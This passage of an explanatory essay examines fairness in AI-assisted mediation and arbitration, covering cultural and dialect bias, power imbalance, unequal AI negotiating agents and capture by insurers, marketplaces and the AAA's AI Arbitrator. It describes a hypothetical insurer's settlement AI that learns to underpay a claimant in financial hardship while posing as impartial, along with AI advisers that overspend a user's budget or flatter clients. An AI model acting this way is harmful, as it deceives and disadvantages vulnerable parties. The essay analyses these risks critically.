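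The models in CCD-Bench leaned toward consensus, and the AI mediator in the jersey dispute calmed sellers down, so the results don't suggest that models simply favour the blunter party. A model that looks for explicit requests but discourages anger would best suit a party who is calm and explicit. It would disadvantage Sam, who hints, and a seller who loudly defends her honour. This is an inference from tests of advice and values, however, and mediation could turn out differently.

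### A test on mediation

Direct tests are scarce. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,661 conversations in which people from different countries argue. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. Six models had to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. They were right 11.3% to 35.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among the six possible turns. Most of their wrong choices were too early, and five of the six models tended to choose an early turn regardless of what the conversation contained.

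The models also wrote messages to the parties, which Lee and colleagues judged by how far one speaker moved toward accepting the other's culture as equally valid. All six models produced some movement, though less than the messages GPT-4o-mini had written for the benchmark. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding conflict. A mediator could therefore score well when a party who communicates indirectly has only stopped arguing.

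The test doesn't show which party a model favours, because the conversations have no settlement terms to compare. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by current standards. No published experiment seems to have measured whether people get worse terms when an AI mediator is less familiar with their way of handling conflict.

### Answering in another language

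The language of a conversation can change a model's advice about conflict. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, 600 questions about problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. In English, the models chose confrontation (raising the issue directly with the person or an authority) 34.1% of the time. When they read and answered the questions in twelve other languages, the average fell to 28.8%, and they more often chose to reframe the problem, compromise or seek mediation. A model that coached Dana in English and Sam in another language might therefore encourage Dana slightly more often to press her case.

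Won and Hu didn't check the advice against what native speakers would say, so the shift doesn't prove that models follow local manners. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the moral judgments of 13 models changed with the language, but that the values behind those judgments only sparsely and inconsistently matched the speakers' own. Jeripity Venkata found that a change of language can move models in opposite directions. When the stated country was the same, Claude's advice was more group-minded in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist.

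An AI mediator's judgments may vary with language especially in contested disputes. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a model's moral ratings differed most across nine languages when a case involved an institution but left the outcome uncertain. When the text stated that the institution had failed, the differences shrank to the level seen in ordinary personal dilemmas.

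Bilingual people often judge moral questions differently in a foreign language, according to research cited in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026). A party who has to negotiate in a second language may therefore weigh an offer differently than they would in their first, and may also be less fluent than the other side.

### Dialect and predicted preferences

AI models can treat two people who both write in English unequally because of their dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found models described African Americans positively when the text mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models in settings close to common disputes. Nine associated African American Vernacular English with more negative adjectives when the speaker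 was a neighbour, and all ten did so when the speaker was a roommate.

Deleting names and other personal details wouldn't remove this bias, because the dialect is in the party's sentences. A deployer could have software rewrite both statements in standard English, but AI rewriting can make people sound more extreme and less angry, as the experiment with British writers showed.

Dialect can also affect systems like the Habermas Machine, which predicts how each person would rank possible statements. Members of its team warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who naturally write in non-standard English. Even a fair voting rule can then count rankings that those people would not have given. For example, if the system predicts one party's choice between two proposals correctly 90% of the time and the other's 80% of the time, it is wrong about the second party twice as often.

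The actual gap is unknown. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings of answers, were about 4% less accurate on average with African American Language. But those models predict what raters like, not what a particular speaker wants. The Habermas Machine's team suggests letting people see and correct the predictions, and having the system ask a question when it is unsure. However, the system would not ask if it were confident but wrong.

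### Asking, prompting and local models

The most promising remedy is to ask the parties how they want the conflict handled. An intake chat could ask each of them privately whether to pass on requests in their own words, whether they need to consult anyone, and what they would like the relationship to be afterwards. It could also ask each party to divide points among a list of possible issues, which would let Sam show how much the mornings matter without making a demand. However, a party can present a tactical demand as a matter of honour, and the two sides may want incompatible procedures.

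Cultural prompts are easier to use but less reliable than switching languages. When Won and Hu had models answer in English as a native speaker of another language, confrontation fell only to 32.3%, a drop about a third as large as the one from using the language itself. The advice was also less concrete and gave people less help in planning what to do.

A model built in a party's own country may handle that country's idioms and law better, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the country's values. Rahman and Salam found that models' choices had more to do with the company that built them than with its country, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, fell into different groups. The dialect bias reported in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* also appeared in models from East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Mediation procedures can also come from abroad, even when the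 disputes are local. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated 330 Chinese civil disputes using stages inspired by a Harvard handbook. They also classified the parties' behaviour by assertiveness and cooperativeness. Someone who avoids conflict scores low on both, although in Ting-Toomey's theory avoiding conflict can be a way of being considerate.

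A human co-mediator who knows a party's community could catch hints that the model misses, but would cost more. Pairing mediators from different backgrounds also may not reduce disparities. In the small Albuquerque samples, the unadjusted gap between Anglo and minority claimants was about as wide with one Anglo and one minority mediator as with two Anglo mediators.

### Stereotypes and unequal traditions

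Adapting to a party's assumed culture can itself be stereotyping. If the mediator knows only that Sam's parents came from Korea and decides he must be indirect, it may treat a sincere "that's fine" as a hidden refusal. Lee and colleagues try to limit this risk by classifying what people say in a given turn rather than the people themselves. Similarly, whatever a person's background, a mediator can respond to a mention of early mornings by asking whether they matter.

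The objection doesn't justify using one procedure for everybody, because that procedure also comes from a particular culture. Rahman and Salam recommend that models offer several options and name the values behind each. A mediator could offer every party the same choices, such as direct talks, messages through the mediator or a meeting with relatives present. The parties would then choose their own procedure, and the mediator wouldn't have to guess their culture.

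Sometimes the parties disagree about the tradition itself. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career after marriage, and she doesn't want to. The models supported her career much more strongly than national survey averages would predict, and the study counts this as bias. But if most people in the couple's country agreed with the husband, a mediator whose advice matched the national average would side with him against his wife, whose view is also part of their culture.

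A mediator can follow a tradition's procedure without treating its usual outcome as settled. Suppose custom gives a family house to the eldest son, the law gives his sister half, and she says she will accept whatever the elders decide. The elders can attend and speak first. But the mediator should tell her privately what the law gives her and ask what she wants. She may still choose to give up her share to keep peace in the family, and the mediator should respect that if she chooses freely. If she can't safely refuse, the mediator should stop and refer her to a person who can help.

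## Whether a mediator should offset unequal power

A woman who can't safely refuse her family's elders is an extreme case of unequal power, but most disputes involve some imbalance. Suppose a tenant has moved out and wants her $2,000 deposit back, and the landlord says she ruined the carpet. He can wait six months for a settlement, while she needs the money for her next flat. He has had fifty such disputes and knows what the law counts as ordinary wear. He may also argue better, which often helped advocates persuade model judges. She may be afraid of him, or of a bad reference. And if the talks fail, he keeps the deposit unless she sues, so he has the better alternative to settling.

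A mediator can offset some of these advantages more than others. It can explain the law on carpets in a minute, but it can't give the tenant six months' savings.

### What a better alternative is worth

Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over walking away, is also a common prediction of what two equally skilled bargainers will agree to. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. If A can get *a* elsewhere and B can get *b*, the rule gives A

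a + (100 − a − b)/2.

Each party gets what it could have had without an agreement, and they split the rest equally. If they are dividing 100 and neither has an alternative, each gets 50. If A can get 40 elsewhere and B can get nothing, an agreement adds 60 to what they would have without one. Each gains 30, so A ends up with 70 and B with 30. The product of their gains is 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 10 × 50 = 500 if they split the 100 evenly.

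The formula also covers other kinds of power. If neither side has an alternative but B would lose 20 without a quick settlement, *b* is −20 and the split becomes 60 to 40. The formula makes no distinction between a threat of violence and a rival offer, so if A threatens B with something as bad as losing 100, A gets everything.

Nash's rule also satisfies swap invariance, because if the parties' names are exchanged, the larger share still goes to whoever has the better alternative to a deal. An even-handed mediator who follows the rule, or simply lets the parties bargain, therefore carries existing inequality into the settlement.

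How much unequal power affects the agreement depends on the model of bargaining. In another standard model, the parties take turns making offers and lose by delaying. A can't gain there by threatening to leave for 40, because A already expects 50 and B knows it. A's alternative matters only if it is worth more than 50, or if A can benefit from it during the talks, as a landlord does when he can use a deposit.

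### The argument for rebalancing

Mediators call the attempt to offset such advantages power balancing, or empowerment. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Unequal power changes what people agree to, even when the mediator treats them alike.
2. Much of this power has nothing to do with who is right. The tenant's savings don't affect who damaged the carpet.
3. A mediator can reduce the effect of some advantages.
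4. A mediator who could do this and doesn't is partly responsible for the result.

If all four are true, a mediator should offset unequal power where it can.

The bargaining example supports the first premise, and the second is true of most of the tenant's disadvantages. The fourth is harder to establish. In support of it, Wing argues in *Mediation and inequality reconsidered* (2009) that relying on neutrality and the parties' self-determination hides how mediation itself produces and reproduces inequality. If Wing is right, a mediator who does nothing about inequality still contributes to it, because the process makes the stronger party's terms look freely chosen.

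Trina Grillo, a mediator and legal scholar, made a related criticism of compulsory mediation in family law in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). Pauli explains in *Trina Grillo* that a woman forced into mediation could be calm and cooperative, or angry and seem bitter and vengeful, and that she went unheard either way. A rule against anger applies to both spouses but disadvantages the one with more to be angry about. An AI mediator that calms people down, as the one in the jersey dispute did, could have the same effect.

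Defenders of mediation can reply that Grillo objects mainly to compulsion and to discouraging anger. A court could change both without asking mediators to favour anyone. But making mediation voluntary doesn't fully answer Grillo, because a spouse who can't afford a trial has little choice. In *Mediation and Social Justice*, Bush and Folger trace the wider dispute to the 1970s, when supporters promised better access to justice and critics such as Laura Nader and Owen Fiss saw a threat to it. They think mediation can support social justice if mediators practise it the right way.

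### Objections to rebalancing

The most obvious objection is that a mediator who helps the weaker party takes sides. Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, goes further and argues that a mediator must be neutral as well as impartial. He imagines a tenant who withholds rent because her landlord painted the walls white instead of dark blue. The tenant would lose in most American courts. A mediator who insists that the tenant pay is impartial, because she would tell any tenant the same and would press the landlord if the complaint were about missing heat and hot water. But she isn't neutral, because she is pushing for a particular outcome. She may also miss a deal that both parties would prefer, such as letting the tenant paint the walls blue and later pay to have them repainted.

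By the same reasoning, a mediator shouldn't push for a better deal for the weaker party. But Stulberg does want the mediator to know the subject, challenge weak claims and suggest ideas. He warns that a mediator who only manages the conversation may let the parties reach uninformed or unfair agreements. He also expects the mediator to deal with a party who can't participate adequately. A mediator could therefore help a tenant who doesn't understand the discussion, but not steer the tenant toward a higher figure.

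Rebalancing might also override the parties' own choices. *Not Suitable For Mediation?* (2014), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, describes a training course in which future mediators discussed their urge to support the less powerful party. They learned to stay as impartial as they could and trust the parties. This is often sensible, since a tenant may prefer $1,200 today to months of arguing over $2,000. But a tenant who has never heard of a legal right hasn't chosen to give it up, so telling her about it respects her choice better than staying silent.

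The stronger party might also leave. In the bargaining example, A gets 70 without the mediator's help and 40 by leaving, so A would still do better by accepting an even split than by leaving. If leaving were worth 60 to A, A would reject the even split and leave, and B would get nothing. This risk limits how far a mediator can rebalance power, but doesn't rule out rebalancing. The limit is tighter when the stronger party has many disputes and can take the next one to a different mediator.

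Finally, the mediator may misjudge who is weaker. *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analysed a videotaped session in which Sheila accused Doreen of failing to return $250 and a CD player. Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat voice, while Doreen was calm and attentive. The mediator helped Sheila tell her story and remarked on how stressful the dispute must be for her. She then asked Doreen to say what had happened "as she sees it". Doreen asked why the mediator thought only Sheila was under stress. The mediator denied taking sides, argued with Doreen and ended the session. The mediator, an experienced professional, said nobody had accused her of bias before.

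Garcia and colleagues think the mediator may have been trying to help the person who seemed less able to take part. They point out that mediators rarely announce such help, so the other party can't correct a mistaken impression. If this mediator had said what she was doing, Doreen could have asked for help too. But announcing the help might embarrass the weaker party or reveal a weakness that the stronger one can exploit.

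### From equal speaking time to refusing to continue

Whether rebalancing power amounts to taking sides depends on what the mediator does. The table lists six interventions, from mildest to strongest, as they might apply to the deposit dispute.

| Intervention | Example | Does it treat the parties alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speaking time | Each party gets ten minutes | Yes |
| Plain-language explanation | The mediator explains "ordinary wear" to both | Yes, though the tenant needs it more |
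| Legal information for both | Both learn what a landlord must prove to keep a deposit | Yes, though it helps whoever the law favours |
| Questions that draw out an unstated interest | The mediator asks the tenant how soon she needs the money | Only if the landlord gets similar questions |
| Warning about a poor deal | The mediator tells the tenant that $300 is far less than a court would probably award | Only if the landlord would get a warning on the same test |
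| Refusal to continue | The mediator stops because the tenant seems too frightened to say no | Yes, but it may leave one party much worse off |

The first three are compatible with impartiality, even though one party may benefit more. Stulberg notes that some mediators would still object to the third because they don't think giving legal information is part of the job. The fourth carries the risk that ended Sheila and Doreen's session.

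A mediator that warns a party about the terms has judged them, so it is no longer neutral in Stulberg's sense. Arguably it is no longer impartial either, unless it announces a test in advance and applies it to both sides, for instance by warning anyone who is about to accept less than their walk-away value. It takes sides if it warns only the party it considers weaker.

A mediator who refuses to continue can hurt the person the refusal is meant to protect. In the bargaining example, if the mediator refuses to help with a 70–30 split, A gets 40 and B gets nothing instead of 30. Refusal makes more sense when a court would give the weaker party something better, or when fear has made her agreement meaningless.

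### Fear and coercion

*Not Suitable For Mediation?* generally favours trusting the parties, but makes an exception where one of them fears continuing violence, because anything the victim says may be partly an attempt to placate the abuser. Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, objects that mandatory mediation turns such violence back into a private matter and makes abusers less accountable. But Graham (2010), in *Law Review Article*, reports the argument of Mary Adkins, then at Yale's Domestic Violence Clinic, that many American states should re-examine their bans and restrictions on mediation in divorces involving domestic violence.

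These positions are compatible if victims may choose mediation but nobody can force them into it. However, an abuser can coerce a victim into choosing it, so a mediator has to screen for coercion before the talks start by asking each party in private whether they can safely disagree with the other.

An AI mediator that works through text can't hear a shaking voice, though such signs are unreliable even in person. StopVAW, a website about violence against women, explains that abused women may not look frightened in mediation while they weigh the risks of defying their partners. In a text exchange, a reply like "Whatever he thinks is fair" could express politeness or fear, and the abuser may be reading the screen or typing the answers.

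There seems to be no published test of how well language models detect coercion in mediation messages. Even a fairly accurate detector would make many mistakes. In a hypothetical example, if 50 of 1,000 cases involved coercion, and the software caught 80% of them but also flagged 10% of the others, it would flag 40 real cases and 95 false ones, and miss 10. A flag should therefore lead to a private conversation with a trained person, by phone or face to face, rather than an automatic refusal to mediate. The ten missed cases are a reason to ask everyone about safety and to let any party stop the process without telling the other side why.

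### Coaching both sides

An AI mediator can give each party a private coach at almost no extra cost. The coach could explain the law, help the party work out what matters most to them and help them rehearse an answer to the other side's best point. A first-time tenant might learn much more from this than an experienced landlord would, so offering it to both could narrow the gap between them. Nobody would have to decide who is weaker, which avoids the mistake the mediator may have made with Sheila and Doreen.

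Coaching mostly addresses information and skill. It can't remove the landlord's ability to wait, but telling the tenant about a cheap small-claims procedure might improve her alternative. In the bargaining example, if B discovers an alternative worth 20, B's share rises from 30 to 40 and A's falls from 70 to 60, even though the mediator hasn't argued for either figure.

A flattering coach could make both sides overconfident, which can leave no terms acceptable to both. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers report that AI already makes cases harder to settle by giving clients unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law. The clients were second-guessing these lawyers' advice, and their complaints don't measure how often this happens. Coaching might even widen the power gap if an experienced party makes better use of it, though researchers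 don't seem to have tested this in mediation. The coach also learns what each party would accept, so the deployer should keep those conversations out of the mediator's input unless the party agrees to share them.

### AI advisers of unequal quality

Parties may also bring their own AI advisers, and one adviser may be much better than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. To measure the cost of a weak negotiator, they compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy.

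Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the price. If a seller's costs were 80% of the price, a 14% drop in price would cut profit by about 70%. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties probably account for much of the result.

Some weak models also failed to follow their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. A party advised by a model like this might agree to pay more than they can afford. Models with larger budgets bargained less hard, which was a problem for wealthier users. Some revealed the budget early and then paid more than the listed price.

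These models are now old, and the goods existed only on paper. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their real belongings. The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and two randomly gave each person either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with Haiku, Opus got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

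People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A tenant with a weak adviser therefore may not complain, and telling the adviser to be tougher may not fix the problem. But the participants were volunteers from one company trading small items, and people in a dispute might examine the terms more closely.

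A weak adviser can also reduce the total gains that the parties divide between them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts worse than no deal. The landlord could therefore lose too if the tenant's adviser overlooks a trade that would help them both.

None of these experiments included a mediator. A mediator could reduce the gap by asking the parties directly about their interests, or increase it by favouring whichever submission is better written. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but a tenant can't choose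 which landlord her dispute is with. A basic service fits mediation better. The deployer could offer both parties the same adviser, although the landlord could still use a better one as well.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between people's AI agents would be worse than the inequality they already face. Many tenants have no one to advise them, while many landlords have lawyers. A tenant with no adviser might gain more from having a mediocre AI agent than she loses from her landlord having a better one.

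## Control by platforms, insurers and other deployers

A deployer that offers both parties the same AI adviser controls how that adviser behaves, and some deployers have a stake in the result. An insurer is a party to every claim it handles, and a marketplace earns its commission from sellers. An adviser controlled by such a deployer is not independent. Capture means that a mediator, arbitrator or AI system serves whoever selects, pays for or configures it, at the other side's expense. A lack of independence makes capture possible but does not prove it. Proof requires evidence that results favour the party in control because of that control.

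### Repeat players and their arbitrators

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that organisations with many similar cases have lasting advantages over people with only one. These "repeat players" know the procedure, write the contracts and can settle cases that might set a precedent against them. This means they can do better even when the judge is unbiased.

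Amsler (1997), in *Employment Arbitration*, looked for this effect in 270 arbitration awards from 1993 and 1994. Employers with more than one case in the sample won significantly more often than employers with only one. Employees who won against these repeat employers recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% for those who won against single-case employers. Amsler's previous study, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes?*, published under the name Bingham (1995), tended to contradict the theory that arbitrators favour employers because employers can pay them more.

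A larger study found the same pattern but did not establish its cause. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, examined 1,213 awards from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), all under procedures that employers had drawn up. Employees won something in 21.4% of cases, but won less often and received less against repeat employers. Colvin notes that large employers have more resources and expertise, which could explain the difference without any bias. They may also settle strong claims early, leaving weaker ones to reach a hearing. But employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer. This is consistent with arbitrators favouring employers who bring them repeat business, though employers may instead return to arbitrators who were already inclined to rule for them.

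Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) could better separate these explanations in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, a study of about 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers. The industry's regulator randomly lists possible arbitrators for each case, and each side strikes some off. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones, whereas two sides that knew the arbitrators equally well would have removed the extremes and left someone in the middle. For a typical claim of $240,000, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded $33,600 less. Firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the consumer had a specialist lawyer, which suggests that it comes from knowing the arbitrators.

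Arbitrators earn money only if they are selected, so they also have an incentive to favour firms. A model of this competition by Egan and colleagues implies that appointing arbitrators without either side's input would raise awards by an average of $60,000. About 60% of the gain would come from ending firms' skilful use of strikes to remove arbitrators from the list, and 40% from arbitrators no longer competing to please firms. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would gain more from each appointment. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the selection pattern comes directly from the random lists.

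Companies that sell AI mediators could face the same pressure. If insurers choose the product and claimants can't compare products, a seller gains customers by making settlements slightly cheaper for insurers, even if no insurer asks for a biased system. There seems to be no published evidence that this has happened.

### What a deployer can adjust

A deployer can influence results in at least six ways, on top of whatever values the model learned from the developer's training. The table shows how each could help the seller in the jersey dispute.

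| Point of control | A change that helps the seller | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to treat the listing as accurate unless the buyer proves otherwise | Nothing |
| Choice of model | The deployer tries ten models and keeps the one that proposes the lowest refunds | At most, the model's name |
| Past cases used as examples | The deployer leaves out cases that ended in a full refund | Nothing |
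| Target | The deployer rewards the system for low refunds | Nothing |
| Range of remedies | The menu offers store credit or a partial refund | The menu, without the missing option |
| Access to logs | The deployer keeps the records of the other five | The buyer's own chat and the final proposals |

Choosing a model is the easiest form of control to defend, because the deployer hasn't altered anything. Suppose ten equally capable models differ slightly in the average refund they propose, with a standard deviation of $3. The lowest of the ten will typically be about $4.60 below the average for the group. If the deployer picks that model, buyers lose that much on average, even though no developer intended to favour sellers.

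Every deployer has to make these choices, so making them isn't evidence of capture. Even hiding the system prompt may have an innocent purpose, such as making it harder for parties to manipulate the mediator. The logs matter most because they would let an outsider check the other choices.

### Two identical insurance claims

The target can produce unequal treatment that nobody asked for. Suppose Ruth and Jack have identical claims against the same insurer, and a court would award each $10,000. Ruth has savings and a lawyer, and won't settle for less than $8,000. Jack is behind on his rent and would accept $5,000. A trial would cost the insurer another $2,000.

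The insurer uses an AI system to settle claims and rewards it for keeping costs low. If a claimant has probability p of accepting $5,000 and otherwise sues, offering that amount costs the insurer an average of

5,000p + 12,000(1 − p).

Offering $8,000, which both claimants would accept, costs $8,000. The lower offer is therefore cheaper whenever p is above about 57%.

The system can estimate p from earlier claims. Suppose people who keep asking when the money will arrive accept $5,000 nine times out of ten, as Jack would. Offering it to someone like him costs an average of $5,700. If people with lawyers accept it only two times out of ten, offering it to someone like Ruth costs an average of $10,600. The system learns to offer Jack $5,000 and Ruth $8,000. This saves the insurer $3,000 compared with offering both of them $8,000, and the whole saving comes out of Jack's settlement.

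Jack's rent has nothing to do with his injury, so it isn't a relevant difference between the claimants. Yet no instruction mentions poverty, and the system would pass a test that swaps only the claimants' names. Deleting Jack's income from the file wouldn't solve the problem if his messages still showed that he was in a hurry.

A human negotiator for the insurer might make the same two offers. That would be hard bargaining, but Jack would know whose side the negotiator was on. The system becomes a captured mediator if the insurer presents it as impartial, and the deception is worse if Jack mentioned his rent in a private chat. The insurer could avoid this by having the system value the injury before it is given any information about the claimant's circumstances, and by rewarding it for offers close to what a court would award.

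### Colossus

Insurers used software to value injury claims long before language models. The best-known program is Colossus, which Computer Sciences Corporation sold to many large American insurers. A claims handler enters the injuries and treatment, and the program converts them into severity points, then uses the insurer's settings to convert the points into a range of dollar amounts.

Insurers "tune" these settings using their past claims. An insurer that left its largest payouts out of the sample would lower later valuations without changing the rest of the program. Mark Romano, a former Allstate manager, described such methods in *Low Ball*, a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation of America.

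The legal disputes over Colossus didn't establish how much claimants had lost. In 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change its procedures after state regulators investigated. The settlement concerned inconsistent tuning and oversight, and did not rest on a finding that Allstate had systematically underpaid people. A class action in Arkansas accused the software's maker and many insurers of using Colossus to underpay claims, and several of the insurers settled. Colossus is therefore good evidence that an insurer can tilt valuations through its choice of past cases, but weaker evidence of how often insurers have done so.

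### Marketplaces and certified dispute bodies

A marketplace such as eBay writes the rules for disputes, collects the evidence, decides who is right and can move the money. It has a reason to favour sellers, who pay its commission, and a reason to favour buyers, who can easily shop elsewhere. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, reported in 2012 that buyers became more active after a dispute whether they had won or lost, and became less active only if the process took more than about six weeks. Rewarding a system for keeping customers would therefore encourage fast decisions much more than correct ones. This incentive doesn't prove that eBay's decisions favour anyone.

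Under Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user who objects to certain platform decisions, such as the removal of a post, can take the case to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies must be financially independent of the platforms, and their staff's pay can't depend on the result. Users pay little or nothing, so most of their funding comes from platforms.

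This changes the incentives but doesn't remove them. Users choose which certified body to approach, so one that often sides with users may attract more cases and fees, the reverse of the pressure on securities arbitrators. But platforms don't have to follow the decisions, and a body they routinely ignore has little to offer users. The bodies must report outcomes to the regulator each year, which should help researchers find out whether either pressure affects decisions.

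### The AI Arbitrator

The AAA's AI Arbitrator helps to decide cases instead of mediating them, but the AAA has published enough about it to show where a deployer's control lies. The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, as the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports, and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

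1. The claimant pays $2,500 and files the claim. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the case can go to ordinary arbitration where the contract provides for that.
2. The parties submit arguments and evidence in writing. The AI summarises the material, and they can correct its summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.
4. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award, with feedback from the arbitrator along the way.
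5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The service is still narrow. *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), by the law firm Brodies, describes it as handling two-party construction disputes on documents, without a hearing. In May 2026 the limit was $25,000. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026, it accepts only claims for money, so a homeowner can't use it to make a builder come back and finish a roof.

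The AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). There seem to be no public figures for the months since. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35% to 45%, but its early figures must have come from testing, since there were no awards by March.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) evaluated the system against completed cases before launch and uses "human parity" as its benchmark, according to its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). A system that matches past awards also reproduces any bias in them. This may not matter much in construction, where both sides are often businesses with lawyers. But the AAA expects to expand into consumer and employment law, Bloomberg Government reports. Colvin found the repeat-employer effect in the AAA's own employment cases, so a system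 trained on those awards could reach human parity and still favour repeat employers.

Letting the AI select the arbitrator resembles the reform that Egan and colleagues think would help consumers. But if a party objects to the arbitrator, for example by alleging bias, the AAA removes that person and the AI picks another. The rules don't limit the number of objections or require the AAA to check whether they are justified. A builder who has fifty cases and knows the roster could use objections much more effectively than a homeowner with one case.

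The human arbitrator is the main safeguard, but the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or merely signed it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. A lawyer writing for Mondaq complains that the AAA hasn't said how thoroughly arbitrators must review the material, and wonders what will happen when the work becomes routine. The draft could also anchor the arbitrator, who has much more reason to heed a reasoned draft than judges had to heed the meaningless figure that lowered their awards.

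The July release notes also list two faults that the AAA fixed. One made binding awards the default when someone filed a case. The other let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. These look like ordinary software errors, and the AAA disclosed them itself. Nothing published so far suggests that the AI Arbitrator favours one side, so it illustrates only the opportunity for capture.

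### What restrains deployers

Deployers can argue that they have too much to lose from a biased system. The AAA, for example, points to a century of trusted arbitration. Concern for reputation protects people best when both sides choose the service and can judge the results. It protects them less when a company writes the service into its contracts, because the deployer then has to please that company as its customer. It also fails when people don't notice that they did badly, as with the participants in Anthropic's market whose weaker AI agents got them worse prices.

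Consent limits the use of the AI Arbitrator today. In January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* quoted the AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, as saying that requests to use the tool had flooded in, a report reproduced in *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Yet two months later there was still no award, which suggests that people do refuse. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance. Almost every American brokerage contract already requires arbitration, and a company could add AI to such a clause, which customers would accept years before any dispute and without much of a choice.

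The right to appeal is limited. Under the AAA's rules, a party can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Federal law lets courts overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed his petition without ruling on the accusation, partly because the dispute was worth less than the required $75,000. The same threshold would keep most of the AI Arbitrator's current cases out of federal court, though a state court might hear them.

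A mediator makes no decision that Jack could appeal. He could challenge his $5,000 settlement if he could prove that the insurer deceived him, but the proof would be in the insurer's logs.

Regulation can address problems that individual parties can't see, but it may target the wrong thing. California enacted a law on September 30, 2026 that forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The AAA had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, warning that such safeguards could hold back useful technology. By July, the AAA had made binding AI Arbitrator cases unavailable in California. It's unclear whether an arbitrator who edits an AI's draft has delegated part of the decision. Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law. Because California's law applies to arbitrators,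 an insurer could still offer Jack an AI mediator.

An older Californian law has arguably done more to expose possible capture. It requires arbitration providers to publish the employer, the arbitrator, the amount claimed and the award in each case, which allowed Colvin to look for repeat pairings. A similar rule for AI mediators could require deployers to report who paid for the system, which model and settings they used, and what each side claimed and received. It would also need to require the legal basis of each claim, which the Californian law didn't. Without that, researchers can't easily tell whether a company wins because it controls the process or because the claims against it are weak.

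## Disputants who manipulate the mediator

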